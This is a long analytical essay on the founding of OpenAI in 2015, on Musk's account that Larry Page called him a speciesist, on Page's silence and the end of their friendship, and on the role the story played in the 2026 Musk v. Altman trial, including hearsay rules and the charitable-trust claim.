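Musk agreed to help start a rival to Google more than three weeks before Page called him a speciesist at the Napa Valley party. Altman had proposed the project in May 2015 and sent a fuller plan in June. So if OpenAI exists because of the remark, either Page had already made it in private before the party, or it affected the project after planning had begun.

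Most of the dates below come from the emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and from the trial exhibits that Field describes in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. The date of the party comes from Tegmark.

| Date (2015) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 25 May | Altman suggests an AI project to Musk |
| 24 June | Musk agrees to Altman's plan for a laboratory |
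| 18 July | Page and Musk quarrel at the party |
| August | Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever meet over dinner |
| 14 August | DeepMind's ethics board meets at SpaceX |
| October | Altman asks Musk for money |
| 20 November | Musk suggests an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it |
| 22 November | Musk suggests announcing $1 billion in funding |
| 8 December | The founders register OpenAI as a nonprofit |
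| 11 December | The founders announce OpenAI |

### Altman's proposal

On the evening of 25 May, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that the answer was almost definitely no. In that case, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first."

Sam Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran, and thought he could get many of the 50 or so best researchers to join. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn about as much as at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation."

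Under the more detailed plan of 24 June, the laboratory would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the right use was not obvious. For the five, Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He hoped Musk would also come by about once a month to talk to the researchers, or at least support the project publicly. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all."

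Altman's plan already contained most of what Musk told the jury he had wanted after Page's insult. It was for a nonprofit that would compete with Google, and Altman expected a continuing discussion about which work to open-source. Musk's three-word reply, sent late at night, was not much of a commitment. Altman had not asked for money, and the laboratory had no staff yet.

Altman did not explain in his May email why Google should not be first, so he presumably expected Musk to agree. Fortune reported that the two men spent weeks discussing their fears about AI before founding OpenAI, and some of those conversations may have come before the email.

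### What the date of the remark changes

If Page first called Musk a speciesist on 18 July 2015, the remark came 54 days after Altman proposed the project and 24 days after Musk accepted the plan. In that case it cannot have caused either, but it could have made Musk more determined and so affected how much money and time he gave.

Isaacson's date of 2013 for the remark is probably wrong. If it were right, the remark would have come early enough to be a cause of the whole project, and it would help explain why Musk welcomed Altman's email. But the remark would then have come about two years before the plan for a laboratory, which Altman proposed. In those two years, Musk tried to keep DeepMind away from Google but did not start a laboratory of his own.

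Page may have called Musk a speciesist in private, during one of their late nights in Palo Alto before May 2015, and Musk may then have passed his alarm about Google on to Altman, who turned it into a proposal. This order of events suits Musk best, but no published email or named witness supports it. Altman may not have needed prompting, since he wrote about beating Google as if the idea were his own.

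### From the dinner to the announcement

The dinner at the Rosewood Hotel came a few weeks after the party. Brockman dates it to August 2015 on his blog, where he writes that OpenAI was then "just an idea". He, Sutskever and a handful of others each brought their own ideas, but Musk and Altman, who had already agreed on a plan in June, had a "crisp vision of building safe AI".

Lopatto and Field reported that Brockman told the jury the dinner was in Menlo Park, where the Rosewood is, and that Musk arrived an hour late. Isaacson puts it in neighbouring Palo Alto and writes that Musk and Altman decided over dinner to found a nonprofit laboratory, which they named OpenAI. But the emails show that Altman was still calling it "YC AI" on 20 November, and that two days later he, Brockman and Sutskever were thinking about new names.

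The dinner mattered mainly because of the people it brought in. Brockman writes that he and Altman started putting together a team afterwards. That made the project much more concrete than it had been in June, which could explain Musk's growing involvement that autumn without any reference to Page.

In October, according to Field, Altman suggested that Musk start with a commitment of $100 million and asked whether he could add $30 million over five years. Altman hoped to have Gates on board within a week but did not expect money from Mark Zuckerberg, who had his own AI laboratory. He also proposed that he and Musk be the first members of a safety board that would act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. Musk wanted to settle governance first because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction".

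On 20 November Altman told Musk that the laboratory would be a nonprofit registered in Delaware. Musk objected to plans to pay researchers partly in Y Combinator stock, which he thought would confuse their incentives. He wrote that it would be "better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is the usual legal form of a large American company, and its shareholders can receive profits.

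These emails are awkward for Musk's testimony. He told the jury that he had wanted an open-source nonprofit, the opposite of Google, but four months after the party he was proposing that a company of the same basic kind as Google do at least part of the work. PBS reported that Savitt asked him about the emails on cross-examination.

Musk later came to support the nonprofit. In another email that November, he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a tax-exempt charity with no company attached. He expected it to eventually bring in more than it spent, but the surplus would stay in its reserves. He mentioned a "great call" with Brockman, which may be the one Brockman thanked him for on 22 November. If so, he changed his mind within about two days. His lawyers could fairly say that he chose a nonprofit in the end, but he seems to have done so while working out pay and ownership with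 Altman.

Brockman's draft announcement of 22 November put the laboratory's funding at $100 million. Musk thought this would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending" and suggested $1 billion. He promised to cover whatever the other donors did not. Donations never reached $1 billion. OpenAI says the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others.

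Musk also drafted the opening of the announcement on 8 December, because he thought it was the part everyone would read and journalists would quote. The final version kept much of his wording.

On 11 December, the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. After the announcement, Musk wrote to the team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but that he liked the odds.

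### The founders' reasons

None of the published emails from OpenAI's founding mentions Page or the word "speciesist", although the founders told one another and outsiders in some detail why they were starting it.

Altman wanted to spread the benefits of AI and avoid concentrating control of it in a few hands. In his version of the opening paragraphs, he wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". Google's lead was Musk's reason to start a laboratory, and Altman saw the same danger in May 2015. But Altman testified at the trial that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead, according to CNN's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

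Brockman had been looking for a way into the field before he met Musk at the dinner. When he was leaving the payments company Stripe, he told Altman he was thinking about "doing an AI thing", and Altman said he was too. In November 2015, Brockman wrote to Musk that he wanted to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company."

In January 2016, Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. In September 2017, he and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship".

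Among the explanations of why OpenAI was founded, Musk's own from April 2016 is the most useful for testing his testimony. That month, a New York Times researcher asked his office to respond to Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears of AI "hysterical". Musk wrote to his chief of staff, Sam Teller, that powerful technologies are double-edged, and gave the example of a Microsoft chatbot that had quickly turned "incredibly negative". He wrote that the wise course was to be cautious and make sure that no one company or person controlled AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

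Musk had good reason to leave Page out of a statement meant for a newspaper, since the quarrel was private and involved a former friend. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that Page's remark didn't matter to him. But the email does show that, nine months after the party, he had a complete explanation for OpenAI that didn't include the remark.

### Why the founders thought two laboratories were safer than one

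The founders assumed that nobody could stop AI, so they concentrated on who would build it. A laboratory that reached superintelligence well before its rivals might be able to use it however it liked. If the laboratory's leaders wanted power or made a serious mistake, nobody else would have a system strong enough to resist theirs. In February 2016 Musk described DeepMind's approach as a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

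The argument for a counterweight to Google does not depend on Page's character. He was a frightening person to have in charge of such a laboratory if he really didn't mind whether humans survived, but someone who thought he was kind and careful could still have wanted a counterweight. Musk later applied the same argument to Hassabis, and Brockman and Sutskever applied it to Musk.

In Isaacson's account of the dinner, the founders asked whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or a large number of independent ones would be safer. They preferred many independent systems because these would act as checks on one another. Brockman added a condition in March 2016, in an answer he drafted for Wired's fact-checkers and sent to Musk for approval. He wrote that many AI agents could keep a bad one in check if they had "about the same capabilities". Musk thought this sounded good.

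One more laboratory would not produce many AI systems, so the founders also planned to publish their work. Musk told Isaacson that they wanted "a Linux version of AI", after the free operating system that anyone can copy and change. If thousands of people could build on OpenAI's code, Google would face many competitors.

A nonprofit suited this plan because it had no shareholders who would lose money when it gave its work away or held back something dangerous. Musk's draft announcement described the laboratory as "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns".

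The nonprofit form also helped with hiring. OpenAI could not match Google's pay, and Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Altman reported on launch day that the new staff were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Brockman testified that the nonprofit mission gave OpenAI the "moral high ground" over competitors such as DeepMind, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

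The case for many systems is strongest if the main danger is that someone will use AI to seize power, and much weaker if it is that a laboratory will lose control of its own system. Suppose that each laboratory that builds a superintelligence has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of it, that a laboratory with no rivals has a 20 per cent chance of seizing power, and that competition eliminates this second danger.

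| | One laboratory | Five laboratories | Ten laboratories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that at least one loses control | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| Chance that one seizes power | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of either disaster | 24% | 23% | 40% |

These figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on which danger is larger. In this example, five laboratories are barely safer than one, and ten are much more dangerous. If the chance of a seizure of power were 10 per cent instead of 20, the total risk with one laboratory would be 14.5 per cent, clearly lower than with five.

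A counterweight is a sensible response to Musk's fear of a dictatorship but a poor one to his fear of a "Terminator" scenario, since every additional laboratory is another place where that scenario could begin. A well-behaved superintelligence might stop one that had escaped, but only if it existed in time and was at least as strong.

### The race objection

The usual objection to OpenAI is that a second laboratory makes AI arrive sooner and leaves less time for safety. A laboratory with no close rival can test a system for an extra six months without losing its lead, but a competitor could overtake it during that delay. Both laboratories also have to spend more on researchers and computers, and every success attracts new investors to the field.

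OpenAI was supposed to be free of commercial pressure, but it had to keep up with Google to be a counterweight, and it felt that pressure almost from the start. The day after the launch, expecting counteroffers from DeepMind, it raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. In February 2016 Musk wanted the team to achieve something significant within six to nine months and to work with "a high sense of urgency". Three days later he wrote that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". By December he was complaining to colleagues at Neuralink that a nonprofit had less urgency.

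Hassabis raised a narrower objection, to publishing the technology. *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026) identifies him as the sender of the January 2016 message warning Musk that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous". The message linked to a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders, and within the hour Sutskever summarized the post as arguing that if AI improves itself very suddenly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe one.

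Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

That answer deals with Hassabis's objection but has a serious drawback. If OpenAI stopped publishing just as AI became powerful, the world would have a few closed laboratories at the most dangerous moment. That outcome would be much closer to the option that the founders, in Isaacson's account, rejected at the dinner.

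In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote to Musk about another problem. He said that if OpenAI kept publishing its research but couldn't seriously compete with Google, it might "in fact be making things worse", because Google, the company OpenAI existed to balance, could easily copy its advances and use them at a much larger scale.

In his May 2015 email, Altman gave the usual reply to the race objection, which is that if AI was going to happen anyway, a second laboratory would mostly change who built it first. The reply has some force, because Google, Facebook and Baidu were already competing for researchers before OpenAI existed. But Altman argued only that AI was inevitable, not that its timing was fixed, and ten more years of safety research before it arrived could matter a great deal.

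OpenAI also sped up AI development. Metz and colleagues write that Google "scurried" to release its own chatbot after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By then, several OpenAI researchers had left to start Anthropic, another competitor. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes the founding principles of OpenAI and Anthropic as giving way to an arms race for market share.

Musk's remark about Page makes the objection harder to answer. If Google was dangerous because its leader did not care about human survival, a rival that only kept pace would not have removed the danger. OpenAI would have needed to reach superintelligence first, or at least in time to restrain Google's system, so Musk had more reason to race the more seriously he took Page's answer.

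### Musk's concession

In July 2026, two months after losing his lawsuit, Musk accepted much of the objection that founding OpenAI had sped up the AI race. In an interview at a Tesla factory in Texas, he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which at the time "had more or less a monopoly on AI". He said Anthropic then grew out of OpenAI and became the leader in the field. All this had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention", he said, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a partial transcript of the interview.

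Musk said that "all roads lead to acceleration", so one could either be sad about it or take part. He did not call the founding of OpenAI a mistake. He doubted that people should press a stop button if they had one, because he thought the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone.

Musk's admission that OpenAI sped up AI deserves some weight, since he had spent years presenting the laboratory as a safety measure. But his fatalism also suits him, because if every choice speeds up AI, nobody can blame him for founding OpenAI or later starting xAI. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* makes a similar point about his decision to "look on the bright side", which it says "conveniently serves his own interests".

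But he still held to the idea behind the counterweight. In the same interview he proposed that leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, get a week or two to inspect one another's new models before release and report any dangers to the US and Chinese governments. "The competitors can keep each other honest," he said. This repeats the argument from the 2015 dinner, except that the laboratories would check one another by inspection, which might slow a release down instead of speeding it up.

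### Was the remark necessary?

According to Courthouse News, Musk testified that OpenAI would not have existed if Page had not called him a speciesist. That would be true only if OpenAI could not have been founded without Musk, and he would not have helped found it without the insult.

OpenAI may well have needed Musk. Altman texted him in February 2023, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you," in a message quoted by Fortune (2026). Altman had a reason to flatter Musk, whom he also called "my hero", because he was trying to placate a famous critic. But Musk's promise of up to $1 billion made the laboratory look serious next to Google, and his name helped it recruit. However, Altman and Brockman had each been thinking about starting something in AI, and other donors eventually gave about twice as much as Musk. Without him, the two might have founded a smaller laboratory, or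 one that belonged to Y Combinator.

It is much less likely that Musk needed the insult to join Altman's plan. He had wanted to keep AI out of Page's hands since 2013, and he agreed to the plan before the party. If Page had insulted him earlier in private, the insult would have come before the agreement, but that would not show that Musk would have turned Altman down without it. He would still have feared AI and distrusted Google's lead.

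The remark could more plausibly have been one of several compatible motives. Quartz (2026) reported that the dispute with Page had "spurred" Musk. Metz and colleagues write that Musk was motivated both by his conviction that Page's optimism was wrong and by his anger about losing DeepMind. Savitt told the jury that Musk's ultimate concern was winning the race with Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026).

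Musk became much more committed after the party. In June Altman was asking him for advice and perhaps a monthly visit, and by late November Musk was guaranteeing the laboratory's funding and writing that he couldn't be "lukewarm about this". The quarrel may have contributed to that change, as may the ethics board's meeting in August, the dinner, or the people Altman and Brockman were recruiting, who had "super impressed" him. The emails do not show how much each of these mattered.

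It is also possible that Musk came to use the insult as shorthand for a much longer worry about Google. This would explain why he could give his reasons in 2016, and again to The Economist in 2026, without relying on it. A single word from a former friend is easier to remember than three years of unease about a company's market position, and it makes a better story. If Musk told it that way to the jury, he need not have been lying, because people often remember the moment that summed up a decision as the moment they made it.

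This is the best reading of his statement in court, although the quarrel may also have strengthened his resolve. Musk had already replied "Agree on all" to Altman's emailed plan before he argued with Page by the pool.

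## Page's side and the end of the friendship

Every detailed account of the quarrel comes from Musk, his guests, or writers who relied on them. Page does not seem to have given his own version publicly. His public statements about AI are much milder than the views others attribute to him, and the best-known ones predate the party in the Napa Valley.

### Page on AI in his own words

In February 2007 Page told the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that some people at Google were trying to build AI on a large scale, and that it was closer than most people thought. He pointed out that human DNA takes up about 600 megabytes when compressed, less than an operating system, and inferred that the brain's algorithms were probably not very complicated. Someone who reasons like this will find it easy to believe that a machine could have a mind, but no view about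 how to treat such a machine follows from the argument.

Page talked about AI at more length when the broadcaster Charlie Rose interviewed him at the TED conference in March 2014, two months after Google announced that it was buying DeepMind. In *Where's Google going next?*, Page (2014) called DeepMind's work one of the most exciting things he had seen in a long time. He showed its program playing old video games, which it had learned to play using only the pixels, the controls and the score. He asked the audience to imagine that kind of intelligence "thrown at your schedule". He also described a Google learning program that had discovered cats by itself from YouTube videos.

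Neither Rose nor Page mentioned conscious machines, the possible dangers of AI, or its long-term effects on humanity. Page's silence about the dangers fits Musk's later complaint to CNBC, quoted by Thier, that Page was "quite cavalier" about them. But most chief executives talking about a company they had just bought would have left the dangers out, whatever they thought of them.

Page's comments on privacy are the part of the interview that most resembles Tegmark's portrayal of him. Page worried that people who feared for their privacy would "throw out the baby with the bathwater". He thought that letting medical researchers see everyone's records anonymously would save 100,000 lives that year. According to Tegmark, Page made a similar complaint at the party, that "AI paranoia" would delay a good future. In the 2014 interview, however, Page was talking about saving human lives.

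At the end, when Rose brought up Page's idea of leaving his money to Musk, Page called going to Mars "to back up humanity" a worthy goal. He had apparently had the idea of leaving Musk his money for some time. steve.blog (2014) reports that he mentioned it the year before at an event held by Google X, Google's laboratory for ambitious projects. Page's main point on stage was that a company can deserve people's money as much as a charity does, and he used SpaceX as his example.

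This remark is hard to reconcile with Musk's testimony that Page thought human extinction would be fine as long as AI survived. Someone who believed that would have little reason to pay for a backup of humanity. The remark is only moderate evidence, because Page may have changed his mind in the following sixteen months, or may have admired Musk's ambition more than its purpose. He could also have thought humanity well worth preserving but considered digital successors an acceptable second best. The remark is consistent with the milder views in Tegmark's book and the Times, where Page welcomes digital life and expects humans to merge with machines.

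### Page's silence

Neither Page nor Google appears ever to have commented on the story. Metz and colleagues spoke to more than 80 people for their 2023 history and quoted Hassabis, Hinton and Altman by name. The version that the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette printed has no comment from Page or Google and doesn't say that either declined to comment. Business Insider's *Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring human species* (2023), which followed up the Times article, has no comment from them either.

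Roytburg reported Musk's accusation and included no reply from Page. Page "hasn't commented", according to *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*, TechCrunch's article on the testimony.

There is also no sign that Page testified. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, as witnesses, along with "others". The radio station 94.1 The Duke (2026) adds Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as well as Shivon Zilis and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Both lists are partial, so the lawyers could have named Page as a possible witness and never called him. But reporters wrote so much about the insult that they would hardly have left him out if he had testified. Their coverage does not mention a deposition from him either.

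Page had good reasons to stay silent even if Musk's account was wrong, so his silence is not necessarily an admission, although most people would want to deny having said that human extinction would be fine. A reply would have drawn him into a lawsuit between two of Google's competitors and kept the story in the news. He would also have had to explain what he did say, which was startling even in Tegmark's account. He had also stayed silent before 2026, giving no public answer to Tegmark's book, the Carlson interview or Isaacson's biography.

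Page's silence can't be strong evidence for Musk's account if Page would probably have kept quiet either way. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that he would stay silent if the account were true, and an 80 per cent chance if it were false. These figures are guesses, but under them someone who began by thinking the account as likely true as false should raise its probability only from 50 to about 54 per cent. Even if his silence were an admission, nobody could tell which version he was admitting to, because the published versions attribute quite different views to him.

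### How Sutskever left Google

Musk's more personal explanation for Page's silence towards him is that he took Ilya Sutskever from Google. Sutskever had joined Google through the 2012 auction and was one of the researchers at the dinner with Musk and Altman in August 2015. By 20 November, Altman was planning to put Sutskever on the new laboratory's board with himself and Musk, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

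Sutskever had still not fully committed himself on 11 December, the day of the announcement. That morning Altman warned Musk about DeepMind's counter-offers and said it had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the field's main research conference. Musk first asked whether "Ilya" had "come back with a solid yes", and he offered to phone anyone who seemed uncertain. The announcement was due at 1:30 p.m. At 12:15 Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word.

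Sutskever told the jury in May 2026 that Google had offered him $6 million a year to work for DeepMind, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026). WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* gives the same figure. His testimony is consistent with a February 2016 email in which Brockman worried about what would happen if Google offered another researcher "the numbers they threw at Ilya". Thier puts Sutskever's salary at OpenAI at $1.9 million, plus a large starting bonus. The salary was less than a third of Google's offer, but far more than the $275,000 OpenAI paid most of its founding team.

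By the time of the trial, his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. He could hardly have expected this in 2015, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to give him.

Musk claimed most of the credit for hiring Sutskever. "I came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people," he testified, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). He also said that Page and Sergey Brin repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay. The emails show that Musk badly wanted to hire him. When Musk offered to call anyone who was uncertain "personally too", he may have meant that he had already called Sutskever. But Altman got Sutskever's final answer, and Brockman sent out the laboratory's offer letters.

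Sutskever's testimony gives Musk's claim some indirect support. Fortune (2026) reported that he testified to admiring Musk as an entrepreneur early on, so Musk's involvement may have helped attract him. He later found Musk's push for a controlling stake in OpenAI "aggressive". Press reports of his testimony do not describe any conversation with Page or Brin about leaving, or name who persuaded him to go.

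Musk probably helped recruit Sutskever, but not alone. Google also tried hard to keep him, although the offers in the emails and in Sutskever's testimony involve DeepMind, which Hassabis ran. Only Musk says that Page and Brin personally intervened. They may well have done so, since Google was willing to pay Sutskever $6 million a year.

### When the two men stopped speaking

The published explanations of the break differ on both its cause and its date.

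| Account | What ended the friendship | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metz and colleagues, 2023 | The argument at the party comes just before the break | Soon after the party, in summer 2015 |
| Business Insider, 2023 | Disagreement about the dangers of AI | – |
| Musk to Carlson, 2023, quoted by Thier | Page "got very upset" about OpenAI | After OpenAI's creation |
| Musk to Isaacson, 2023, quoted by Thier | Musk had personally recruited Sutskever | After Sutskever's recruitment |
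| Musk in court, 2026, quoted by Dawn | Page refused to speak to him "ever again" | After Sutskever's recruitment |
| Musk to Tablet magazine, 2026, summarised by 虎嗅网 | Musk feared that Google's AI would get out of control | – |

If Page cut Musk off over Sutskever, he probably did so in November or December 2015 or soon afterwards, at least three months later than the Times account implies. The two men met again at DeepMind's ethics board on 14 August, but they could both have attended after falling out, and Metz and colleagues describe Page as already Musk's "former friend" by then.

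Both dates could be right if the friendship ended in stages. Musk had a reason to keep his distance after the insult in July, which he later called "the last straw". Page had no obvious new grievance that summer, but he had several by December. Musk had helped to start a rival to Google and was taking one of its best researchers. He had also sat on DeepMind's ethics board at its August meeting, after agreeing to Altman's plan in June. Hassabis felt double-crossed over that meeting, and Page could easily have felt the same.

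Sutskever's recruitment is therefore the best explanation of why Page refused to speak to Musk again. It fits the dates and gives Page a motive, which the argument at the party does not. However, Musk is the only known source for what Page felt. The story also makes Musk look good, since in it he loses a friend for the sake of AI safety and gets credit for OpenAI's most important hire. But he told it to Isaacson before he sued, so he did not invent it for the trial.

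Fortune's 2016 list of secretly close business leaders seems to contradict all this, but the evidence of friendship that Thier cites alongside it is older. Page made his remarks on stage in 2014, and his joke about Musk being "kind of homeless" comes from Vance's book, published in May 2015. If Fortune relied on similar material, its list shows only that the break was not yet public.

Page's public praise in March 2014 is better evidence, because it came from one of the two men. It means the friendship is very unlikely to have ended in 2013, even if they had already argued about AI by then. The praise also came a few months after Musk had tried to stop Page from acquiring DeepMind, so Page either did not know about that or did not hold it against him.

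This order of events matters for Musk's claim that OpenAI exists because of Page. TechCrunch's article describes a "falling-out" with Page as one of Musk's main reasons for co-founding OpenAI, but also says that the friendship "didn't survive OpenAI". Both can be true only if "falling-out" refers to the argument. The friendship ended after OpenAI was under way, probably as a result.

Musk recalled to Isaacson that he had told Page a "countervailing force" would not have been necessary if Page had been less cavalier about AI safety. If Page did refuse to see him because of Sutskever, they were by then arguing about different things, since Page was angry about what Musk had done to Google and Musk was justifying it by criticizing Page's views on AI.

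### Musk's later remarks about Page

In November 2023 Musk told Lex Fridman that he wanted to repair the friendship. "We were friends for a very long time," he said, according to TechCrunch. His testimony two and a half years later that Page would accept human extinction is unlikely to have helped him do so.

In autumn 2026 Musk began to praise Page's ideas. In October he said that Page might be right about exploring the galaxy by 2100 with self-replicating probes (Fraga, 2026, *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia*). Such probes would copy themselves as they travelled, so they could spread without humans on board. Tegmark heard Page make a similar argument by the pool, that life could fill the galaxy only in digital form.

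On 8 November Musk wrote that Page had made "many accurate predictions", in reply to a podcast host who had heard that Page expected 99.999 per cent of computing to take place in space. EconoTimes' *Musk Backs Secondhand Page Claim as Google Tests Orbital AI* (2026) could not confirm the figure because it had no statement from Page. Musk was again discussing an opinion that Page had not expressed publicly.

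Despite the praise, Musk repeated the old story in an interview that Tablet released on 1 December, according to 虎嗅网. He told of Page calling him a speciesist and said he had founded OpenAI so that an important AI laboratory would care about humanity's future. He still sided with humanity, though he thought humans might turn out to be only the boot loader for superintelligence. Page is not known to have replied to the praise or the accusation.

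## What the story did in the trial

The story could help Musk's case only as evidence of why he donated to OpenAI and what he wanted the donations to achieve. Page's insult proved nothing about how OpenAI's leaders behaved, since the quarrel most likely took place before OpenAI existed and none of the people Musk later sued took part in it.

### Why Molo wanted the jury to hear it

Molo called Musk as his first witness, and Musk was talking about Page within the hour. Jurors needed a reason why a businessman would give $38 million to a laboratory and take no shares in return. Musk gave them a memorable one when he testified that the head of the leading AI company had told him he did not care what happened to people.

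The story also offered an alternative to the defence's portrait of Musk as an angry and jealous competitor, as Local News Matters summarised it. It presented him more sympathetically, as a man who had fallen out with a close friend over humanity's survival.

Sympathy mattered because the documents had not settled the case. Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that there was still no conclusive evidence, and quoted Gonzalez Rogers saying the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe."

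Even before the trial, OpenAI (2026) told the judge in a filing that Musk's change to the remedies he was asking for was a tactic in "a coordinated PR campaign". The filing shows that his case against OpenAI and its leaders still included two fraud claims, and the story would have been more useful for those. A person suing for fraud normally has to show that he relied on a false promise, and someone alarmed by Page had good reason to rely on a promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Musk dropped the fraud claims later that month, so the story's main legal use was in the charitable trust claim.

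### What it could and could not prove

A year earlier, in March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers had refused to block OpenAI's conversion while the case was pending because it "remains a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also noted evidence that Musk himself had considered making OpenAI a for-profit company.

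The claim had several parts, and the story bore on only one of them directly.

| What Musk had to establish | Could the story help? | More direct evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He wanted his money to serve a specific charitable purpose | Yes, by explaining why he wanted a laboratory unlike Google | His emails of autumn 2015 |
| He made that purpose clear when he gave | Very little, since Page did not receive the money | His messages to Altman, and Altman's replies |
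| OpenAI's leaders broke the purpose | No | The 2023 deal with Microsoft and the leaders' own stakes |
| He sued in time | No, and it may have hurt him | What he knew about the Microsoft deals, and when |

A donor can have a specific motive for a gift without restricting how it is used. In the judge's hospital example, suppose the donor gave because his mother had died there of cancer. Unless he gave the money for cancer research, the hospital could use it to repair the roof, even if everyone knew about his mother. Similarly, Page's insult could at best explain why Musk gave, but it could not show what terms he had set. None of the published founding emails mentions the insult.

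Musk's lawyers needed other evidence to fill that gap. They argued that he had attached conditions to his money in October 2015 by insisting on settling governance first. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Altman wrote weeks later of a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and spreading it widely. The published emails, however, attribute the phrase "pure play" to Musk. A message from Altman would be close to a promise about how OpenAI would use the money, while one from Musk would show that he had told Altman what he wanted as a donor. Either would be much better evidence of a trust than a conversation with Page.

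According to Courthouse News, Musk also testified that Altman had reassured him, in conversation and in writing, that OpenAI was committed to being open-source and a charity. If the jury believed him, these assurances linked his fear of Google to the terms of his gifts.

The story could also hurt Musk's case, because if he gave the money so that Google would not control AI alone, OpenAI arguably achieved his purpose by becoming rich. Altman testified that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only through a for-profit structure, and said of the accusation that he had stolen a charity, "It feels difficult to even wrap my head around that framing," according to Axios. The defence repeatedly reminded jurors that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion.

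Molo responded in his closing argument that a bank robber who takes a million dollars cannot defend himself by pointing to the $100 million he left behind. He added that the nonprofit had hired its first employees only a month before the trial and mostly made grants instead of doing AI research, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. This was his better point, because a foundation that gives away money is neither a rival to Google nor its opposite. But it depends on what OpenAI's founders agreed to build, so the jury could accept it without believing any of Musk's testimony about Page.

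### Page's words and the hearsay rule

Musk could quote Page because, under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an out-of-court statement is hearsay only if a party offers it to prove the truth of what it asserts. If a stranger shouts that a bridge has collapsed, for example, a driver can repeat the shout in court to explain why he turned round, but not to prove that the bridge collapsed.

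Musk's lawyers were obviously not offering Page's word "speciesist" to prove that Musk was one, so it was not hearsay. Page's other reported answer, that human extinction would be fine as long as AI survived, is not hearsay when used to explain why Musk became alarmed, but it is when used to prove that Page really held this view. For that second use, a lawyer would need an exception, possibly Rule 803(3), which covers statements about the speaker's own state of mind at the time. The more familiar rule, for statements by an opposing party, did not apply because Musk was not suing Page or Google.

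Molo did not need a hearsay exception for his client's testimony. Musk's reasons for giving depended on his having taken Page seriously, even if Page was joking or tired of the subject. They also depended on Page having said something of the kind. Musk could testify to that because he took part in the conversation, and the other side could cross-examine him about it.

It is unclear whether anyone objected to the story. Courthouse News mentions a "few objections by Savitt" while Molo was questioning Musk but does not describe them. No press account of that afternoon reports a hearsay objection or an instruction that jurors consider Page's words only for their effect on Musk. Under Rule 105, a judge must give such an instruction if a party asks for it in time, so if the judge gave none, it might be only because Savitt did not ask. The court reporter's transcript would show whether there was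 an objection or an instruction.

Savitt had little to gain from objecting. He would probably have lost, and an instruction to the jury would have made them hear about Page a second time. Without one, some jurors may have believed that Google's co-founder welcomed human extinction. That was unfair to Page, but it did no obvious harm to Savitt's clients.

### How the defence answered

No published report describes Savitt disputing that Page called Musk a speciesist. He did challenge the story about Obama by asking whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. Asking the same question about Page would have been a mistake, because Tegmark had described the argument in a book nine years earlier.

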